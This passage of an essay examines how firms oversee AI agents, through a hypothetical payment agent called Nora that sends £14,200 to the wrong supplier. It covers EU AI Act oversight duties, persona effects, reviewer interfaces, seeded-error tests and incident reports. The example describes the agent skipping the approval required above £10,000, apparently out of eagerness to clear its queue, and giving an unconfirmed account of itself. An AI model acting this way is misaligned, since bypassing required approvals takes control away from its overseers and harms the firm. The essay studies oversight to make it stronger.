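European law deals with the overseer more directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support, according to the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*.

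These duties don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery from 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The high-risk category would therefore probably include an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that only pays invoices.

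An awareness duty may not achieve much. Training and instructions don't seem to prevent the bias, so an overseer could be aware of it and still miss the wrong supplier. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on the provider, although the system's design and the context of its use also cause the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

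These rules mostly determine what a firm owes to outsiders and, in Europe, what tools and authority an overseer should have. The firm can still decide privately that the supervisor was careless. It also has to work out for itself how to make another wrong payment less likely, and the evidence for the commonly suggested safeguards is uneven.

### Plainer names and wording

Renaming Nora "Payment Agent 3" is the easiest safeguard but probably one of the weakest, since a name alone does little to make an agent seem human. ALEX-3 already had a product's name, yet some managers checked its work less carefully. If its job title was the reason, the firm should take Nora off the organisation chart and could keep the name.

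The evidence on wording is just as mixed. Freire and colleagues review several experiments that changed how a system talks. In one, replacing "the system" with "I" did not make the system seem more human overall. In another, empathetic language made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly labelled a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. If a firm bans one cue, the effect may depend on which other cues remain.

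How people describe an agent to one another may matter more than how it describes itself. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which presenting an AI as an agent or as an instrument affected how people divided responsibility between the AI and its creators. That is a good reason to write "the payment system sent the money" in a report to the board. Freire and colleagues suggest calling AI agents "agentic tools", which acknowledges that they act but doesn't imply that they bear responsibility. The paper doesn't test whether the term changes anyone's behaviour.

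Explaining the technology to operators can backfire. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which school students spent a week learning to program Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Afterwards the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they didn't see it as significantly less human. If people follow bad advice because they think its source is intelligent, a course that mainly impresses them is a poor safeguard. A better course would show the supervisor Nora's own failures with similar supplier names.

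The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed other ways to break the illusion, which Freire and colleagues also report. A chatbot could regularly invite users to change its personality, or occasionally drop out of character to remind them what it is. These are only proposals, and they address users who may have forgotten that they are talking to software, whereas Nora's supervisor knows this.

Removing a persona also has drawbacks. Human-like features can make a system easier and more comfortable to use, and Freire and colleagues think that removing all of them may be neither feasible nor desirable. A firm that removes Nora's personality to make the supervisor more cautious could even make the supervisor trust the system more, since participants in Chen and colleagues' study trusted "tools" more than "companions".

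Operators could also lose information. Telling an agent never to sound emotional might remove a warning sign, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's panic, without fixing its bad reasoning. If "eager to clear the queue" correctly predicts when Nora skips approvals, banning all such descriptions would leave the next supervisor without a useful prediction. A reasonable compromise is to take the agent off the organization chart, drop its claims to feelings, keep a distinct name so that operators can tell from the logs which agent did what, and allow descriptions of character that someone has tested.

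### An owner who can act

Most advice on oversight is to make one person responsible. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), that person needs permission to intervene, the skill to do it, a correct picture of what is happening and the willingness to act. The intervention must also be feasible, which depends on how much time and effort it takes and what it costs the organisation.

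A supervisor may not meet these conditions even if the job description suggests otherwise. Nora's supervisor may have a stop button but know that pressing it leaves 300 invoices unpaid by five o'clock. The firm could make stopping less disruptive by keeping a manual process ready, or by letting the supervisor pause only payments to suppliers with similar names. Gaube and colleagues also warn that targets can undermine oversight by rewarding people for accepting AI output quickly. If the firm rates the supervisor on invoices cleared per day, the supervisor has a reason to do fewer checks.

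Adding overseers doesn't necessarily increase oversight. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four cases. In the hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for overseeing the same system, so each could leave the problem to the other. The managers who asked for a second review of ALEX-3's work may have been doing something similar. If the firm wants two people to check large payments, it could ask one to verify the supplier and the other to verify the amount and the approval.

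Specialists in several fields developed the framework, and it makes sense, but the four cases show only that people can fill it in, not that firms that follow it have fewer accidents. The experiment by Faas and colleagues supports one part of the framework, since people felt less responsible when they had no choice, but it doesn't show that people who feel responsible check better.

Limiting the agent is different from limiting the overseer. The drone's overseers lost options, whereas a payment tool that blocks unapproved payments above £10,000 takes an option away from Nora and gives the supervisor a real decision to make. The drawback is that every large payment now waits for a person. If there are too many, the supervisor may start approving them unread, and the log will show approvals for payments that nobody checked.

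### Fixed standards and better displays

An overseer with authority still has to notice the error. Agents often produce a record of their steps to help with this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use such records, in three studies with 12 people each. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser and the user can watch, edit its plan or take over.

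In the opening study, people and the agent together often got things wrong. When asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, they gave a wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In another task, the agent was supposed to order a pizza. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

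People's idea of a correct answer also shifted as they worked. One participant noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. This is a good reason to set the standard before anyone sees the agent's work. For Nora, the standard could be that the supplier's name, bank details and amount match the invoice exactly, and that any payment above £10,000 has a recorded approval. A supervisor who has to tick "exact match" is less likely to accept Harlow Print as close enough.

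The next study gives this idea some support. The team tried three summaries of a finished task and asked people whether the agent's answer was right. People found the most errors with a summary that set out what the task required, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A tidy account of sensible steps can apparently reassure people much as a competent manner does.

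The team then built a new interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and compared it with the existing one. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two means measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome with the new interface | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Time taken to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final judgement | 0.18 |
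| Confidence that the agent was right, when people had missed an error | 0.85 |

People found errors faster, but their final judgements were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had got it right. The study had only 12 participants, too few to rule out a worthwhile gain in accuracy or a small loss.

In the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, the interface lowered c by making each check faster, without clearly changing d, the chance that a check catches an error. This is still useful if operators spend the saved time on more checks. But an operator who feels sure about the last payment has less reason to open the next one. A firm that asked its staff whether they liked the new screen would probably get favorable answers that didn't reveal the errors they were missing.

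Gaube and colleagues also recommend clear standards for what counts as a problem. Neither they nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a standard that an organisation writes once and applies to every task. Such a standard would cover only the faults somebody has thought of, and a supervisor who has checked for those may stop looking for others. It would therefore be sensible to update the standard after each new kind of failure.

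### Seeded errors

Since confidence is a poor guide, the firm could measure checking directly by adding false payment requests to the supervisor's queue, blocking them from being paid, and counting how many the supervisor catches. Wiles and colleagues measured managers' checking in much the same way, so the method works for researchers.

Suppose the firm plants 20 errors in a month and the supervisor catches 12, or 60%. If the supervisor also found six real errors that month, there were probably about ten, so about four got through. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%, so the total number of real errors might be as low as 7 or as high as 17. The estimate also assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the planted errors are absurd amounts while Nora's real errors involve near-identical supplier names, the estimate will greatly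 overstate the share of real errors the supervisor catches.

The catch rate also affects whether checking is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a $1 check was worth its cost because the operator caught 80% of errors. If the operator catches only 41%, as managers did with the AI tool's drafts, each $1 check saves only $0.82. The firm would then do better to improve the checks or prevent the errors than to demand more of the same checks.

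A firm could use the same method to test whether Nora's persona does any harm, by presenting the agent as Nora to some supervisors and as Payment Agent 3 to others. But it would need nearly 400 planted errors under each name to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, which a bank could manage but a firm with one supervisor couldn't.

It is less clear whether planted errors make people more careful. Telling supervisors immediately about each one they miss might make them more alert for a while, as a visible failure seemed to do for the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. But every planted error takes up time, and supervisors may resent what feels like a trap, especially if the firm uses the results to discipline them. They may also learn to recognise the fakes.

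### Incident reports

The last safeguard is to record what happened without deciding too early why. Elish quotes Jerome Lederer, a leading air accident investigator, who argued in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain an accident. Lederer wanted categories that separated, for example, errors induced by the aircraft's design from errors due to ignorance, the environment or deliberate bad practice. A similar record for agents would separate the observed actions from the motives people infer, and include what the humans could see and do. The table shows what such a record might look like for the payment to Harlow Print.

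| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed actions | The supplier search listed Harlow Print first. The agent selected it and sent £14,200. The record contains no approval. |
| Controls | The £10,000 limit was only in the agent's instructions. The payment tool accepts any amount. |
| The supervisor's position | The payment left before it appeared in the supervisor's queue. The supervisor can pause the agent but can't change the tool. |
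| The agent's own account | The agent wrote that it had been in a hurry. Nobody has confirmed this. |
| Possible motive and test | Eagerness to clear the queue. Rerun large payments with and without a deadline in the instructions. |

This format allows talk of motives but puts it in a separate row, where readers can see that the motives are guesses and how someone could check them. The row on the supervisor's position guards against the moral crumple zone because it covers what the supervisor could have done before anyone considers what they did wrong. The row on controls directs attention to whoever set up the tool.

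A form with separate rows for actions and motives has not been tested for AI agents, though Heraghty and colleagues' experiment with accident reports gives it some indirect support. Filling it in would take longer than writing "Nora got careless", and busy people may copy the agent's own account into the actions row, as the participant with the pizza order might have done.

The timing of the report may matter as much as its layout. The operators at Three Mile Island got the blame within days, while the Therac-25's manufacturer got it after months of investigation. The supervisor could record the observed actions on the day of the payment and leave the cause blank until someone has rerun the Harlow Paints invoice.
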